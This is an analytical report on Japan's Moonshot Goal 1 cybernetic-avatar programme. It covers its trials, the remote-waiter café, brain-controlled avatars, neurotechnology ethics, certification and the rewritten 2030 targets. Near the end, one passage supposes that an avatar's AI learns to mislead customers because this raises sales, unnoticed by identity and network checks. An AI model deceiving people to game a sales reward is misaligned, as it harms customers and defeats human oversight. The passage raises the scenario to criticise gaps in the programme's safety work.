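Researchers on Ishiguro's project had run 94 field trials by September 2025. The operators and users included children, doctors, patients and politicians. Across Goal 1, trials or commercial services had reached nine of the 16 industries that Japan uses to calculate its GDP. The table lists some of the largest demonstrations. The first two come from JST's *Development of a CA which has a humanlike presence and a lifelikeness* (2023) and the others from Hagita's presentation.

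| Demonstration | Scale |
|---|---|
| Care of older people, by early 2023 | One operator with five physical avatars, at one site in Tokyo and two in Osaka |
| Office reception, by early 2023 | One operator receiving visitors at three offices in Tokyo, Kyoto and Osaka |
| Avatar Land, Osaka, September 2024 | A 20-day test of a platform that can run 1,000 avatars of different kinds |
| Shopping centre in Dubai | One operator with ten avatars |
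| Ishiguro's pavilion at Expo 2025, Osaka | 12 hours a day for 184 days, with more than 18,000 performances |

The Expo run is good evidence that the platform is reliable. The avatars there carried the programme's new certification mark. But neither the Expo nor the 1,000-avatar test shows how many avatars one person can manage, because the platform connects many operators as well as many avatars. Hagita does not report what the avatars in the 20-avatar record were doing, how often they needed help or how many mistakes they made.

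The Dubai trial came closest to the original target, with one person and ten avatars. It was part of an alliance with the Dubai Future Lab, which ATR's *The Ishiguro Project* describes as developing a way for one operator to control several avatars with help from a large language model. Hagita says that a trial with operators inside and outside the country increased sales, but he gives no figures and does not compare the speed or accuracy of ten avatars with those of one.

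Two studies had a comparison group. In one, Kawahara and colleagues tested the listening system on 18 university students, three at a time. Nine talked to an avatar with an operator on call and nine to the AI alone. The group with an operator gave higher ratings for understanding, smoothness and satisfaction, but this was only a small pilot.

The aquarium study was much larger. Over 13 days in November 2021, Sakai and colleagues collected answers from 391 visitors at two booths. Visitors were more satisfied with a recommendation from the operator than with one from the robots alone. However, the robots used a simple AI that searched visitors' answers for keywords and put the name of a souvenir into a prepared script. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that a person would still do better than a modern language model.

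Both studies compared a shared operator with no operator. Neither study compared an operator running ten avatars with an operator running one, as the original target implied. That comparison would show whether service gets worse as the operator's attention is divided.

### A café with remote waiters

The Avatar Robot Cafe DAWN ver.β opened in Tokyo in June 2021. Its waiters, known as pilots, have disabilities or illnesses that make it hard to leave home, and they work from home or from hospital. They talk with customers through OriHime, 23-centimetre-tall robots that stand on the tables. A larger version on wheels brings the food and drinks. Some pilots control their robot with their eyes.

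Normally each pilot operates one robot, so customers meet one pilot at the door and another at the table. The pilots wanted to look after the same customers throughout, as waiters do elsewhere. In *"I am both here and there"*, Barbareschi, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) worked with six pilots to develop a system that let each pilot switch between four robots. The first robot greeted the customers, the second assigned them a table, the third took their order and the fourth brought the drinks.

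The robots needed little AI for this. The pilot selected a place on a map, and the serving robot followed lines on the floor to reach it. Gestures such as waving were ready-made. This left the pilot free to talk at the table while the drinks were on their way.

The researchers tested the system for one hour with 24 customers at six tables, then surveyed the customers and interviewed the pilots. Customers liked having the same person serve them from start to finish, though some didn't know which robot to look at. The pilots enjoyed the extra responsibility but found it mentally demanding. One kept having to check on the serving robot during conversations. Another was driving that robot when a customer waved at it, but couldn't respond because they were also talking to someone at a table.

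The trial had no comparison group, and 16 of the 24 customers had been to the café before, so they may have been unusually sympathetic. On a normal seven-person shift only three pilots look after tables, so the new system might save labour, but the researchers didn't measure this. A longer trial followed in May and June 2023. JST's *Social and embodied augmentation technology* (2023) says it lasted six weeks and included both parallel control and pilots who served customers as animated characters they had designed.

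By September 2025 more than 100 people were working as pilots, some every day and others once a month, according to Hagita's presentation, although "more than 60" also appears on one of its slides. The café had served about 160,000 customers, and a trial in Denmark had employed 13 disabled people. These jobs are probably the clearest social benefit of any Goal 1 project. All six pilots in the 2023 study had struggled to find satisfying work before they joined the café. But the benefit did not depend on each pilot operating several avatars, since the café already employed 65 pilots when each normally operated a single robot.

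### Several people, one avatar

Minamizawa's project has tried two ways for a pair of people to operate one robot. They can divide the work, for instance by having one person move the arm and the other the hand. Or software can merge their movements in a fixed ratio:

x = w x₁ + (1 − w) x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the positions that the two operators choose for the robot's hand, and w is the weight given to the first operator. When w is 0.5, the hand goes to the midpoint. Averaging can steady a shaky movement, and it lets an expert guide a beginner. It fails when the two operators have different but equally good plans. If one wants to reach around the left side of a cup and the other around the right, the hand goes down the middle and knocks over the cup.

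At the café, two people with severe disabilities used a shared robot for a month to decorate pancakes to customers' orders. JST reports that they felt in control and more creative together, but doesn't compare their work with what either could do alone. The project has also combined the two arrangements in a system with two operators and three avatars, and built another that lets one person play table tennis at two tables at once.

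Operators can also share a conversation. In *Collection and Analysis of Dialogues Provided by Two Speakers Acting as One*, Arimoto, Higashinaka and colleagues (2020) had two operators pretend to be one person, partly as a way to train new staff. When an avatar can work alone for several minutes, any free operator can help it. In the earlier example, ten avatars with one operator had an average wait of about 60 seconds. If two operators shared 20 avatars, the wait would fall to about 42 seconds with the same staffing per avatar, because one operator could help while the other was busy. This makes pools of operators more practical than one heavily loaded person, and CSTI's new target for 2030 accordingly has several people operating ten or more avatars or robots.

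### Who is speaking?

Ishiguro's project developed moral computing to make avatars more hospitable by softening an operator's rude remarks without changing their intention. If an operator mutters "We're closed, you're too late," the avatar might say "I'm very sorry, but we have closed for today."

Other remarks are harder to rewrite without changing what they mean. "You've obviously worn this" accuses the customer of lying. A polite version, such as "I'm afraid we can't accept items with signs of wear", states a rule and drops the accusation, which the operator may have meant. A shouted "Don't touch that!" would lose its urgency if the avatar first apologised for interrupting. Hagita reports no test of whether operators recognise the rewritten remarks as what they meant.

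A customer may therefore hear the operator's own words, a rewritten version of them, or a reply that the AI composed without the operator. The technology makes these hard to tell apart. At the aquarium, Sakai and colleagues used the same voice-changing settings for the operator's live speech and the robot's recorded lines, so that the robot's voice stayed the same when a person took over. Kawahara and colleagues were more open in their pilot, and showed users an image indicating whether they were talking to the operator or the AI. Even so, their long-term aim was for every customer to have an experience equivalent to talking to a human.

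Shineha's (2025) review lists manipulation, accountability, transparency and loss of identity among the ethical issues that matter for cybernetic avatars. Accountability is the most practical of these. If the software softens an operator's "No" into "We'll see what we can do", the customer may reasonably take it as a promise the operator never made. A record of both versions would at least show where the change occurred.

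Moral computing is also an odd fit for the café, where the pilots' personalities are part of the attraction, because software that made every pilot equally polite would remove some of that appeal. Although the café's robots all look alike, regular customers could recognise a pilot by the way the robot moved.

### Avatars driven by brain signals

Masatane Muto, a musician and video DJ with advanced ALS, has performed on stage with Minamizawa's team, using extra robotic arms that respond to brain signals. In *Brain Body Jockey project*, Barbareschi, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain that musicians who can't move have difficulty using their bodies to interact with fans during a live show. The arms let Muto gesture again. Keio Media Design's *Brain Body Jockey (B2J)* documents a performance that includes three of Muto's own tracks.

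Ando, Ogino and colleagues (2025) worked with Muto to design a version that uses sound, because ALS generally leaves hearing intact. In this type of interface, the user hears several sounds and concentrates on one. The brain responds differently to that sound, so software can identify it and start the corresponding movement. The robot then completes the movement, as in the plans for Hirata's implant.

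This demonstration had one performer and took place on a stage, where a gesture that comes a few seconds late can still fit the music. A late movement with a hot drink could hurt someone. A better test for everyday use would measure how often the arm makes the movement Muto intended, and how often it moves when Muto intended nothing.

Visitors to Expo 2025 could try a simpler version, moving an avatar with EEG through the Brainpic system from Kanai's project. Hagita lists this as public outreach and gives no accuracy figures, so it isn't evidence of how well the control worked.

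### Will avatars still need operators?

The more avatars one person operates, the less attention each can receive. An operator with ten avatars can give each one at most a tenth of their time, and an operator with 20 can give each a twentieth. If the AI continues to improve, the few per cent of the work left to the operator may become too small to justify their wages. By increasing the number of avatars per person, which is its own measure of success, the programme could therefore make its central idea of a human operator unnecessary.

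Sakai and colleagues raised this question in 2024 because language models were improving so quickly. They concluded that AI could handle simple cases, while people were still better at complex problems and at showing empathy. That division was reasonable then, but it depends on what AI can't yet do, and AI has improved greatly since. Ishiguro's project has already studied avatars with no operator, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary robots. *Public Evaluation on Potential Social Impacts of Fully Autonomous Cybernetic Avatars* (El Hafi, Onishi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of visitors at Avatar Land about such avatars giving physical help in daily life.

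The Moonshot programme treats avatars and autonomous robots as complementary. Its Goal 3 develops AI robots, and Hagita plans a joint demonstration with Goal 1 by 2030. Goal 3 would concentrate on autonomy and hardware, and Goal 1 on remote operation and communications. Both would work on dialogue, vision and AI for physical tasks. A factory could then use robots for routine work and call on a person when something unexpected happened.

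This is convincing for the next few years, because a robot that is right 97% of the time still needs someone for the other 3%. It is less convincing for 2050, because data from remote operation can teach a robot to do what the operator did. Hagita also proposes to share such data between the two goals. The robots in *Reverse to Advance* already alternate between practice, with occasional human help, and further training. Each time an operator solves a problem, the robot may be less likely to need help with it again.

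Some reasons for keeping a person involved would remain even if the AI were better. A customer may want someone who can take responsibility for a decision, and people visit the café partly to meet the pilots. Muto's arms would serve no purpose if Muto weren't the one performing with them. These reasons support avatars as a way for disabled people to work, perform and meet others. They support the original economic case much less, since autonomous robots could also make up for Japan's shortage of workers. The two aims may conflict, because the café would need fewer pilots if each could run ten robots.

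## Who sets the rules for brain data and avatars?

Most of the rules so far are voluntary. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology, but it is not binding. In Japan, discussion of laws and guidelines has barely progressed, according to Keio University's *IoB-S (“Internet of Brains”-Society)* (2026). Researchers funded by Goal 1 are trying to develop rules. Kanai helped to draft the UNESCO text, lawyers in his project plan to propose legislation, and Fumio Shimpo's project has designed a certificate for avatars.

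### What could go wrong

A brain recording can contain more than the person meant to share. Someone who wears an EEG headset to steer a wheelchair may also reveal how tired they are, and better software may later extract information that nobody could read when they signed the consent form. The man who supplied most of the public JapanEEG dataset can't know what people will be able to decode from his recordings in 2040.

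Consent is harder still for a patient who can answer only through the interface researchers are testing, because a decoding error could turn a no into a yes. Kanai's contactless sensors raise a different problem, because a camera that estimates mood from posture and gaze works just as well on people who never agreed to it.

Customers can't see who is controlling an avatar robot. An impostor could take over a pilot's robot or build a copy of it. The Cabinet Office's summary of Shimpo's project also lists the theft of skills as a risk. Someone could steal an expert's skills from an avatar that has recorded how the expert works.

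It is also unclear who should pay when an avatar causes harm. Suppose a café robot spills hot coffee on a customer. The operator may have sent it to the wrong table, the AI may have misjudged the path, the network may have delayed the command to stop, or a hacker may have been controlling it. A log of who was in control would help a court find the cause, but it would not settle whether an operator with ten avatars should have been watching that one. Shimpo's project has promised a legal framework by 2030, but its published milestones do not specify who should be liable.

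Older rules can also cause trouble because nobody wrote them with avatars in mind. *What is the Shimpo Project on Cybernetic Avatars?* (Shimpo, 2025) gives the example of a student who attends lectures through a robot. A Japanese undergraduate needs 124 credits to graduate, and at most 60 can come from remote classes. If the university counts the robot's presence as remote, a student who can't leave home will have difficulty earning a degree, even though the robot is in the lecture hall.

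### Do consumer brain devices work?

Companies already sell headsets that supposedly train the brain. Kanai has argued that BMIs will succeed only if the public trusts them, and his project has written guides to help people judge such products. The first volume of its BrainTech Guidebook is for consumers, and the second is for developers and researchers. The first Japanese version came out in October 2022 and the English one in March 2023. A companion, the Evidence Book, uses systematic reviews of published research to check sellers' claims.

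One of these reviews covers neurofeedback, in which people watch or listen to a signal from their own brain and try to change it. Kimura, Noyama and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of neurofeedback training for improving attentional performance in healthy adults*, found 41 randomised trials and combined the results of 15, with 569 participants. They measured the benefit as a standardised mean difference:

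d = (average score after training − average score in the comparison group) / standard deviation

The result was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.44). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person did better than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if training had no benefit.

Even this small benefit may not come from the brain signal. In many of the trials, the comparison group had no training at all, so the trained group might have improved through practice or because they expected to. In a fairer test, the comparison group gets sham feedback, which looks real but doesn't follow the brain activity that the training targets. Kimura and colleagues found no significant effect in the eight trials that used sham feedback.

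That does not prove that neurofeedback is useless. Eight trials of average size would have about 300 participants in total, and a study that large would still miss a true effect of 0.27 about a third of the time. Some of the 41 trials also used MRI scanners, which are very different from the headsets sold in shops. But a company that promises better concentration has little evidence for its claim, and more than half of the trials did not report whether anyone had side effects. Mitsuaki Takemi, who works on the guidebooks, also co-wrote a review of neurofeedback for movement, Onagawa, Muraoka and colleagues' *An investigation of the effectiveness of neurofeedback training on motor performance* (2023).

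### Lawyers, engineers and manga

Keigo Komamura, a constitutional lawyer at Keio University, leads the project's legal group, the "Internet of Brains"-Society (IoB-S). In its first years the group met about once a month to discuss new technology and its legal consequences. Kanai reports that it also published twelve "Dialogues with Engineers" in a well-known law journal and organised a session at a 2023 summit in Texas on constitutionalism.

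A second phase began in fiscal 2026 and will last five years. The group wants to establish "neurolaw" as a field in Japan, covering theory and practice, and to publish a white paper on the practical problems. It plans study groups with legislators and officials, followed by policy recommendations written with industry. It also plans guidebooks, events and school lessons for the public. Keio University says the group is responding to a gap in understanding between engineers, lawmakers and companies, who have few places to talk to one another.

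Kanai's project also runs Neu World, which uses fiction and manga to gather public reactions to neurotechnology. Stories suit this purpose because few people have an opinion on "neural data" in the abstract, but many would have one on a character whose employer can see when she is bored. The reactions are limited as evidence of public opinion, because people who choose to read science fiction about brain implants are probably not typical, and they may be reacting to the villain more than to the device.

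### What UNESCO asks of governments

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology covers devices that measure or influence the nervous system, and the data they produce. It also covers other data that can reveal a mental state, such as eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance. This is sensible, because a rule limited to brain signals would not have covered Kanai's contactless sensors.

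The table compares some of its requests, as a guide by UNESCO's national commissions summarises them, with work in Goal 1.

| What states should do | Where it matters for Goal 1 |
|---|---|
| Require explicit consent or another legal basis for collecting or sharing neural data, except in life-threatening emergencies | EEG headsets, implants and public datasets |
| Apply similar safeguards to other data that reveal mental states | Cameras and sensors that infer intentions or mood |
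| Keep neurotechnology at work strictly voluntary, and let workers and their representatives share in the decision | Health monitoring of people who work through avatars |
| Make sure that rules on enhancement do not worsen inequality or discrimination | The original aim of augmenting abilities "to the top level" |
| Rule out performance enhancement for healthy children | Any later use of skill-training devices in schools |

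The Recommendation's workplace provisions could prove the most awkward. Hagita wants it to be possible by 2030 to measure people's health objectively, inside the body, while they work through avatars. One of the programme's two measures of success will be the output of avatar work weighed against the operators' mental and physical health. Hagita wants to keep people from overworking, but an employer with the same readings could see who tires first, and workers who declined to be measured might seem to have something to hide. Under the Recommendation, workers could opt out at any time, and employers could not collect the data outside working hours or use them for purposes the workers had not agreed to.

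According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, the Recommendation also asks states to prohibit marketing to people in their sleep and to restrict the use of neural data to "nudge" them. It asks them to prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use enhancement as well. Indirect pressure is harder to recognise than direct pressure, since a waiter whose colleagues each run four robots may feel obliged to do the same without being told to.

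UN News (2025) describes the Recommendation as non-binding guidance on which countries can base national policies. But Inside Privacy points out that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act, and that courts or regulators could cite the new text when they apply existing privacy law. Japan would first have to turn it into legislation, a process Komamura's group hopes to start.

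JST credits Kanai with serving as vice-chair in the drafting of UNESCO's Recommendation and with a central role in international rule-making. Hagita overstates his role by describing the Recommendation as a text that Kanai drew up as vice-chair. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* names Hervé Chneiweiss and Nita Farahany as the leaders of the expert group, which received more than 8,000 contributions. UNESCO's 194 member states then negotiated the wording. Neither JST nor Hagita names a provision that Kanai proposed, so his influence on the content is unknown.

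### A certificate for avatars

Shimpo's conformity scheme sets criteria for an avatar's security, privacy protection and ease of operation. An avatar that meets them may carry the "CA Mark". The mark has protections like those on a banknote, including text too small for an ordinary copier, ink with a pattern that shows only in certain light, a hologram and an invisible digital watermark. When a customer scans the watermark with a phone, an app looks up the avatar's registration.

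The robots in Ishiguro's pavilion at Expo 2025 wore the mark. Shimpo presents this as a way to publicise the scheme, and does not report who assessed the robots or how they scored. The Expo therefore showed that people can scan the mark, but not that the scheme can distinguish safe avatars from unsafe ones.

A genuine mark also cannot show who is operating the robot at a given moment. If an attacker takes over a certified robot, the hologram is still there, and the app still finds a valid registration unless someone has noticed the attack and suspended the entry.

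Japan has also adopted a wider standard, JIS Q 42001:2025, which applies to organisations rather than individual avatars. It is the Japanese version of an international standard for managing AI, and JST praised Shimpo's project for helping to prepare it. Organisations that follow it must assess their AI's risks and effects on people, be transparent and arrange human oversight. ISMS-AC's *Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme* explains that independent certification bodies carry out the audits, while ISMS-AC checks that those bodies are competent. ISMS-AC had accredited two certification bodies by January 2026.

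A café chain could pass such an organisational audit even if one of its robots had a serious security flaw. Shimpo's *AI 規正論 2.0* (2026) therefore proposes "integrated certification", which would check both the organisation and the product, with avatars as the test case.

### Proving who is at the controls

The certificate depends on technology to confirm identities, and this is the weakest part of Shimpo's project. The team is working on three kinds of check. "Operator authentication" lets an avatar confirm who is controlling it. "Avatar authentication" lets the customer confirm who is controlling the avatar. "Avatar notarisation" shows the customer that the robot is not a copy.

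By March 2024 the team had collected eight kinds of biometric data, including faces, voices, irises, palm veins, gait and brain waves, from 912 people. It had also recorded radio signals from 123 devices, because each transmitter has small peculiarities that can identify it. To detect an impostor who takes over midway, the researchers studied how people play video games. According to a progress report published by JST, they found individual habits in, for example, where a player's character looks.

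In August 2025 JST's evaluators gave the project an A, one grade below the S that Kanai's and Ishiguro's projects received. They wrote that the practical value of combining biometrics was unclear and that face recognition on its own was below the international standard. They told the team to use outside tests such as those of NIST, the American standards institute. By March 2026 an overhaul of the authentication team had become a condition for continuing the project.

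Requiring an operator to pass more checks keeps out more impostors but also locks out the real operator more often. Suppose each check accepts one impostor in 1,000 and wrongly rejects the real operator 2% of the time, and the errors are independent. With two checks, only one impostor in a million gets through, but the real operator fails about 4% of the time. With all eight, the real operator fails about 15% of the time (1 − 0.98⁸). Merging the results into one score can reduce this problem, but the system still has to trade security against convenience.

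Many of these checks would also exclude the people who need avatars most. A person with advanced ALS can't walk or sign their name, and may be unable to speak. Brain waves might work for them, but they couldn't replace their brain waves, as they could a password, if the data leaked. A system that recognises operators by their habits could also let an employer or a stranger track them across avatars. The project therefore creates some of the privacy problems that Komamura's group is trying to solve.

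### Should developers write the rules?

Critics could object that many of these people have an interest in the outcome. Kanai runs a company that develops BMIs. Shimpo's mark first appeared on robots from another Goal 1 project, so the programme was in effect vouching for itself. Komamura's group will prepare its policy recommendations with industry, while its plans for the public are mostly educational.

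The programme also sees rules as a way to compete. Hagita's plan lists international standards together with an "open/closed strategy", which usually means sharing some technology to build a market and keeping the rest proprietary. Shimpo hopes that the AI standard will change Japan's image from a country behind on regulation to one ahead on standards. Shimpo avoids the usual Japanese word for regulation, *kisei* (規制), and uses a homophone (規正) that means correcting something by reference to a standard, because the aim is not to dwell on the risks of AI in order to restrict it. This may be good policy, but it would also appeal to developers.

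The best argument for having researchers help write the rules is that outsiders would get the technical details wrong. A legislator who defined brain data as "signals from electrodes" would leave out cameras, and one who didn't know how much muscle activity EEG picks up might assume every headset can read minds. Starting early also helps, because once thousands of people have implants, a new rule on what an implant may transmit could mean surgery for all of them. And researchers with a stake in a field don't always present it favorably, as the neurofeedback review shows.

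This is a good argument for letting developers help draft rules, but not for letting them decide whether their own products pass. As safeguards, governments negotiated the final UNESCO text, and auditors for the AI management standard are separate from the companies they audit. The avatar certificate needs the same separation. Hagita's plan mentions accreditation and certification bodies, but whether they will be independent of the programme is still open. The operators and patients who would live with the rules should also have a say in them, as well as a guidebook to read.

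### What "safety" means in Goal 1

Japanese policy papers often pair *anzen* (safety) with *anshin* (peace of mind). Shimpo defines *anshin* as the peace of mind people have when a system is both safe and reliable. CSTI's new targets for Goal 1 require an avatar infrastructure that provides safety, reliability and peace of mind.

The project teams mean different things by safety. Shimpo's team mainly means security against impostors, hijackers and people who steal skills. Hagita also plans "red/blue teaming", in which one group attacks a system and another defends it. Takeshi Matsumura's team works on reliability, such as keeping many avatars connected where the airwaves are crowded, and has built a simulator for 1,000 of them. For the in-body projects, safety has its medical meaning. Yoko Yamanishi's team, for instance, is preparing toxicity tests for its modified cells.

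Loss of human control over advanced AI is not among these meanings. It does not appear in Hagita's plan for the second five years, in JST's 2025 reviews of the seven projects or in the Cabinet Office's summary of Shimpo's project. *AI 規正論 2.0* mentions it only where Shimpo explains the European AI Act. The Act's preamble lists loss of control over autonomous models and easier access to chemical and biological weapons as examples of "systemic risk". The Act sets stricter duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and Shimpo notes that no Japanese model had reached that threshold. The danger Shimpo describes for Japanese companies is a large fine if they misread the threshold. The paper also mentions Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is not part of the Moonshot programme.

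The standard's requirement for human oversight comes closest to the subject, but it can be met by having procedures. The technical checks would not help much. Suppose one operator is responsible for 20 avatars, and the AI in one of them begins to mislead customers because it has learned that this increases sales. Every identity and network check would pass, because the operator is who they claim to be, the robot is genuine and certified, and the connection is good.

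## Did the programme meet its targets, and why were they rewritten in 2025?

Outside reviewers concluded in late 2025 that Goal 1 had reached all its milestones for that year and had done far better than expected. The original targets weren't due until 2030, and nobody had published a proper test of the only one that included a number. On 28 November 2025, CSTI continued the goal but replaced every 2030 target because AI and humanoid robots had advanced quickly since 2020 and it wanted the programme to produce technology that private investors would pay for.

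### How the review works

Goal 1 goes through four stages of review:

1. Hagita, the programme director, grades each project with the help of advisers.
2. A group of outside specialists assesses the technical quality of the whole programme.
3. A governing committee, with members from universities, companies and research institutes, uses the specialists' opinion to rate the programme overall.
4. CSTI's expert members question the director at two hearings, the Cabinet Office drafts a verdict, and the full council decides whether the goal continues.

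The Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度 CSTI５年目評価実施要領* (2024) sets out the last stage of the review. In 2025 the stages overlapped. CSTI's members held their first hearing on Goal 1 in April, four months before Hagita graded the projects. The governing committee met on 27 November, one day before CSTI's decision, so the Cabinet Office had probably drafted its verdict before the committee finished. For Goals 8 and 9, which came up for review in 2026, the Cabinet Office scheduled both outside assessments before the first hearing. This order is better because CSTI's members can then question a director about the reviewers' findings.

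### The grades

Hagita and twelve advisers reviewed the seven projects on 29 and 30 August 2025. A grade of S means a project has achieved a well-made plan and produced results beyond expectations, while an A means its planning and progress are both broadly appropriate. The four projects without a 2023 grade had started only in late 2022.

| Project manager | 2023 | 2025 | Decision | What the evaluators wanted next |
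|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishiguro | S | S | Accelerate | Faster development, to stay competitive internationally |
| Kanai | S | S | Accelerate | Trials of BMI-controlled avatars in real settings |
| Minamizawa | A | A | Continue | A clear choice of which skills to pass on, and large trials |
| Arai | – | S | Continue | Preparation for first tests in people of a temperature-measuring capsule |
| Yamanishi | – | S | Continue | Preparation for first tests in people, and a debate on which modified cells society would accept |
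| Shimpo | – | A | Continue, with conditions | A stronger authentication team |
| Matsumura | – | A | Continue, with conditions | New staff, and an overall design for many people operating many avatars |

JST cited several results to explain Kanai's S grade, including recordings from pigs' veins, typing through implants at 20 to 50 characters a minute, and a framework that uses AI to coordinate four kinds of BMI. People with cerebral palsy or ALS had also controlled wheelchairs and games. JST's other reasons were better recognition of silent speech, the pianists' exoskeleton and Kanai's work for UNESCO.

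These are real achievements, but whether Kanai "achieved the plan" depends on which plan is meant. The evaluators judged that the project had met the programme's modest 2025 milestone, but it fell well short of Kanai's own version from fiscal 2021, whose target was communication faster than speech. The outside specialists pointed out that the vein electrode was not in the original plan. A programme that encourages risk should reward an unplanned success, but that success isn't evidence that the project met its original goals.

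JST had given the three older projects the same grades two years earlier, in *ムーンショット型研究開発事業 令和5年度プロジェクト外部評価（中間評価）について（目標1）* (2023). Kanai's 2023 S was for software that corrects for differences between people's EEG and selects clean recordings, the Brainpic gaming event, predicting what animals would do, and starting work on the vein electrode. Ishiguro had already met the third-year milestones, and the evaluators expected Kanai to meet them.

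According to the 2023 review, by July of that year one person had operated up to 20 of Ishiguro's avatars, on simple tasks, and up to three people had shared one. Hagita gave the same two maximums in March 2026, so progress had stalled on both. The platform grew in between, from more than 100 avatars to 1,000, although official descriptions of the larger number differ. JST's evaluators counted a cumulative total of 1,000 avatars, while the Cabinet Office's assessment describes a platform that can connect more than 100 at the same time, or 1,000 in simulation.

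The eight outside specialists, who included roboticists working in Italy and Singapore, met on 23 September 2025. According to JST's review of the whole programme, they found that Goal 1 had met all its 2025 milestones, some early. They thought it no exaggeration to say that Japan had an outstanding competitive advantage in the field. They also wanted a fuller account of how in-body avatars would reach patients, and a clearer public explanation of how the programme would raise productivity. The last request points to a serious gap, because Japan's shortage of workers was the main argument for Goal 1.

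### How much are the grades worth?

JST calls the project reviews "external", but under its rules the evaluator is the programme director, Hagita, so he graded projects that he supervises. He also had an interest in the result, because the assessment of the whole programme starts from the project grades and includes a judgement of his management. All twelve people who graded the projects in 2023, including Hagita, graded them again in 2025, along with one new evaluator.

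Some of the advisers also had ties to the projects. Hiroaki Kitano, who also helps to manage Goal 1, is president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, where two of Kanai's principal investigators work. Hideyuki Tokuda is president of the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, which runs Matsumura's project. JST's published results don't show whether anyone stepped aside for these discussions. There is no sign of favouritism towards Matsumura's project, since the evaluators complained that work on the overall design had not started.

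A good argument for giving the director this role is that Hagita meets the project managers every month and visits the projects every year, so he knows their weaknesses better than a panel that meets for two days. Three of the seven projects received an A, and two of those could continue only under conditions.

The best evidence that Goal 1's high marks are meaningful is that the same governing committee gave Goal 3, which develops AI robots, a much lower rating on the same day. JST's *ムーンショット型研究開発事業 令和7年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について（目標3）* (2025) sets out the reasons. The committee was evidently willing to mark a goal down, but it relied largely on reports from the people under review, and much of what they reported for Goal 1 consisted of counts.

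Goal 1's two measures of success in its first five years were the number of industries and the number of people that had used avatars. An industry counted after one trial, so a single test in a bank would be enough to count all of finance and insurance. Hagita also reported that start-ups connected with Goal 1 had raised more than 10 billion yen, but that total includes companies that existed before the programme and might have found investors anyway. The café's 160,000 customers are better evidence, because they show that a service with remote waiters can keep running. None of these figures measures whether an avatar does a job better or more cheaply than the alternatives.

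Comparisons with other countries would have been more useful, but there were few. Ishiguro's researchers had won or placed highly in several international contests, including first place in judging the quality of synthetic speech and third place out of 51 teams in cleaning up noisy recordings. These contests covered parts of an avatar, but there was no common test for a whole avatar, or for the claim that Kanai's project had reached a "world top level" typing speed.

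### The old targets and the new ones

CSTI left the 2050 targets as they were and changed only the steps towards them.

| Area | Original 2030 target | New 2030 target |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar infrastructure | One person operates ten or more avatars on a single task, as quickly and accurately as one avatar | Several people operate ten or more avatars or robots on several tasks, so that anyone can take part in social activities, with infrastructure that ensures safety, peace of mind and reliability |
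| Avatar life | Anyone who wishes can strengthen their physical, cognitive and perceptual abilities for specific tasks; the programme proposes a new lifestyle | Deleted, and replaced by the three targets below |
| Social avatars | – | A proof of concept for remote work with avatars or robots that extend a person's ability to talk, hold things and move, and let people share experiences and combine skills; an avatar that private investors might fund |
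| BMI-controlled avatars | – | Accurate inference of the letters and images a person imagines; a proof of concept that this improves communication for disabled people; money secured for clinical trials |
| In-body avatars | – | Communication between an avatar in the body and the outside; a proof of concept for a treatment with few side effects; money secured for clinical trials |

The Cabinet Office called this an upward revision. The new target does broaden the work, because operators now have to carry out several tasks and the system has to be safe and reliable enough for general use, but the measurable part has become easier. The old target required each operator to run at least ten avatars as quickly and accurately as one. CSTI dropped that comparison, and ten operators with one avatar each would now be enough. Hagita plans to raise the numbers of both operators and avatars "dramatically",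 but the published plan gives no ratio of avatars to operators.

The new BMI target is more concrete than the one it replaced, although it sets no figure for "accurate". It is easy to check whether a project has secured money for a trial, but that also depends on how well the researchers persuade investors. Hirata's implant is the closest to a clinical trial, but it may not count, because its user picks a letter by thinking about closing a hand and the computer never infers an imagined letter. Yanagisawa's experiment, in which patients called up stills by imagining them, fits the wording better but is much further from everyday use.

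CSTI also changed who is supposed to benefit by 2030. The old target was to strengthen the abilities of anyone who wanted it. The new targets for brain and in-body technology are meant to help disabled people and patients, and the BMI target doesn't mention AI. This counts against the idea that the programme is steering brain research towards joining people with AI, at least in its second five years. The programme still has its 2050 target of raising everyone's abilities "to the top level", but none of the 2030 targets is now a step towards it.

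### Why CSTI changed them

In its assessment, CSTI noted that generative AI had made rapid progress and that companies in the United States, China and elsewhere were developing humanoid robots. Avatars were already entering service work with existing technology. CSTI expected them to complement AI robots and wanted closer links between research on the two. It also thought that BMIs had to become a viable business and that in-body treatments needed private funding.

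Several of these points came up in April 2025, when CSTI's members and advisers questioned Hagita. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Takahiro Ueyama, an adviser to the office, objected that reality had overtaken the programme and that its 2030 targets no longer looked very high. Ueyama asked what would happen between 2030 and 2050. Hagita replied that the most important thing was to train younger researchers who would think about society as well as technology. This is a sensible policy, but it leaves open what they should work on. Hagita had already conceded that some results exceeded the 2020 targets, and wanted to upgrade those targets.

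Another member asked what the "new lifestyle" in the old targets was. Hagita explained that the wording dated from 2020, when people worried that giving some people stronger abilities would create new inequalities. The phrase was meant to remind developers to win society's acceptance. Seven months later, CSTI deleted the phrase from the 2030 targets.

Hiroaki Suga, also a member, found a contradiction in the business case. Hagita had presented a think tank's forecast, which he admitted was optimistic, that social and in-body avatars would be worth 5.5 trillion yen in 2030. He had also said there was no real plan to put the electrode for brain veins, so far tested only in pigs, into ordinary healthy people. Suga asked how there could be such a large market for something most people would never use. Hagita answered that the forecast would have to change as the technology became clearer. Earlier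 in the hearing he had described the electrode as a way to find out which signals matter, so that researchers could later measure them with something people swallow or stick on the skin. That would make a larger market possible, but the programme would first have to show that a patch can pick up the same information.

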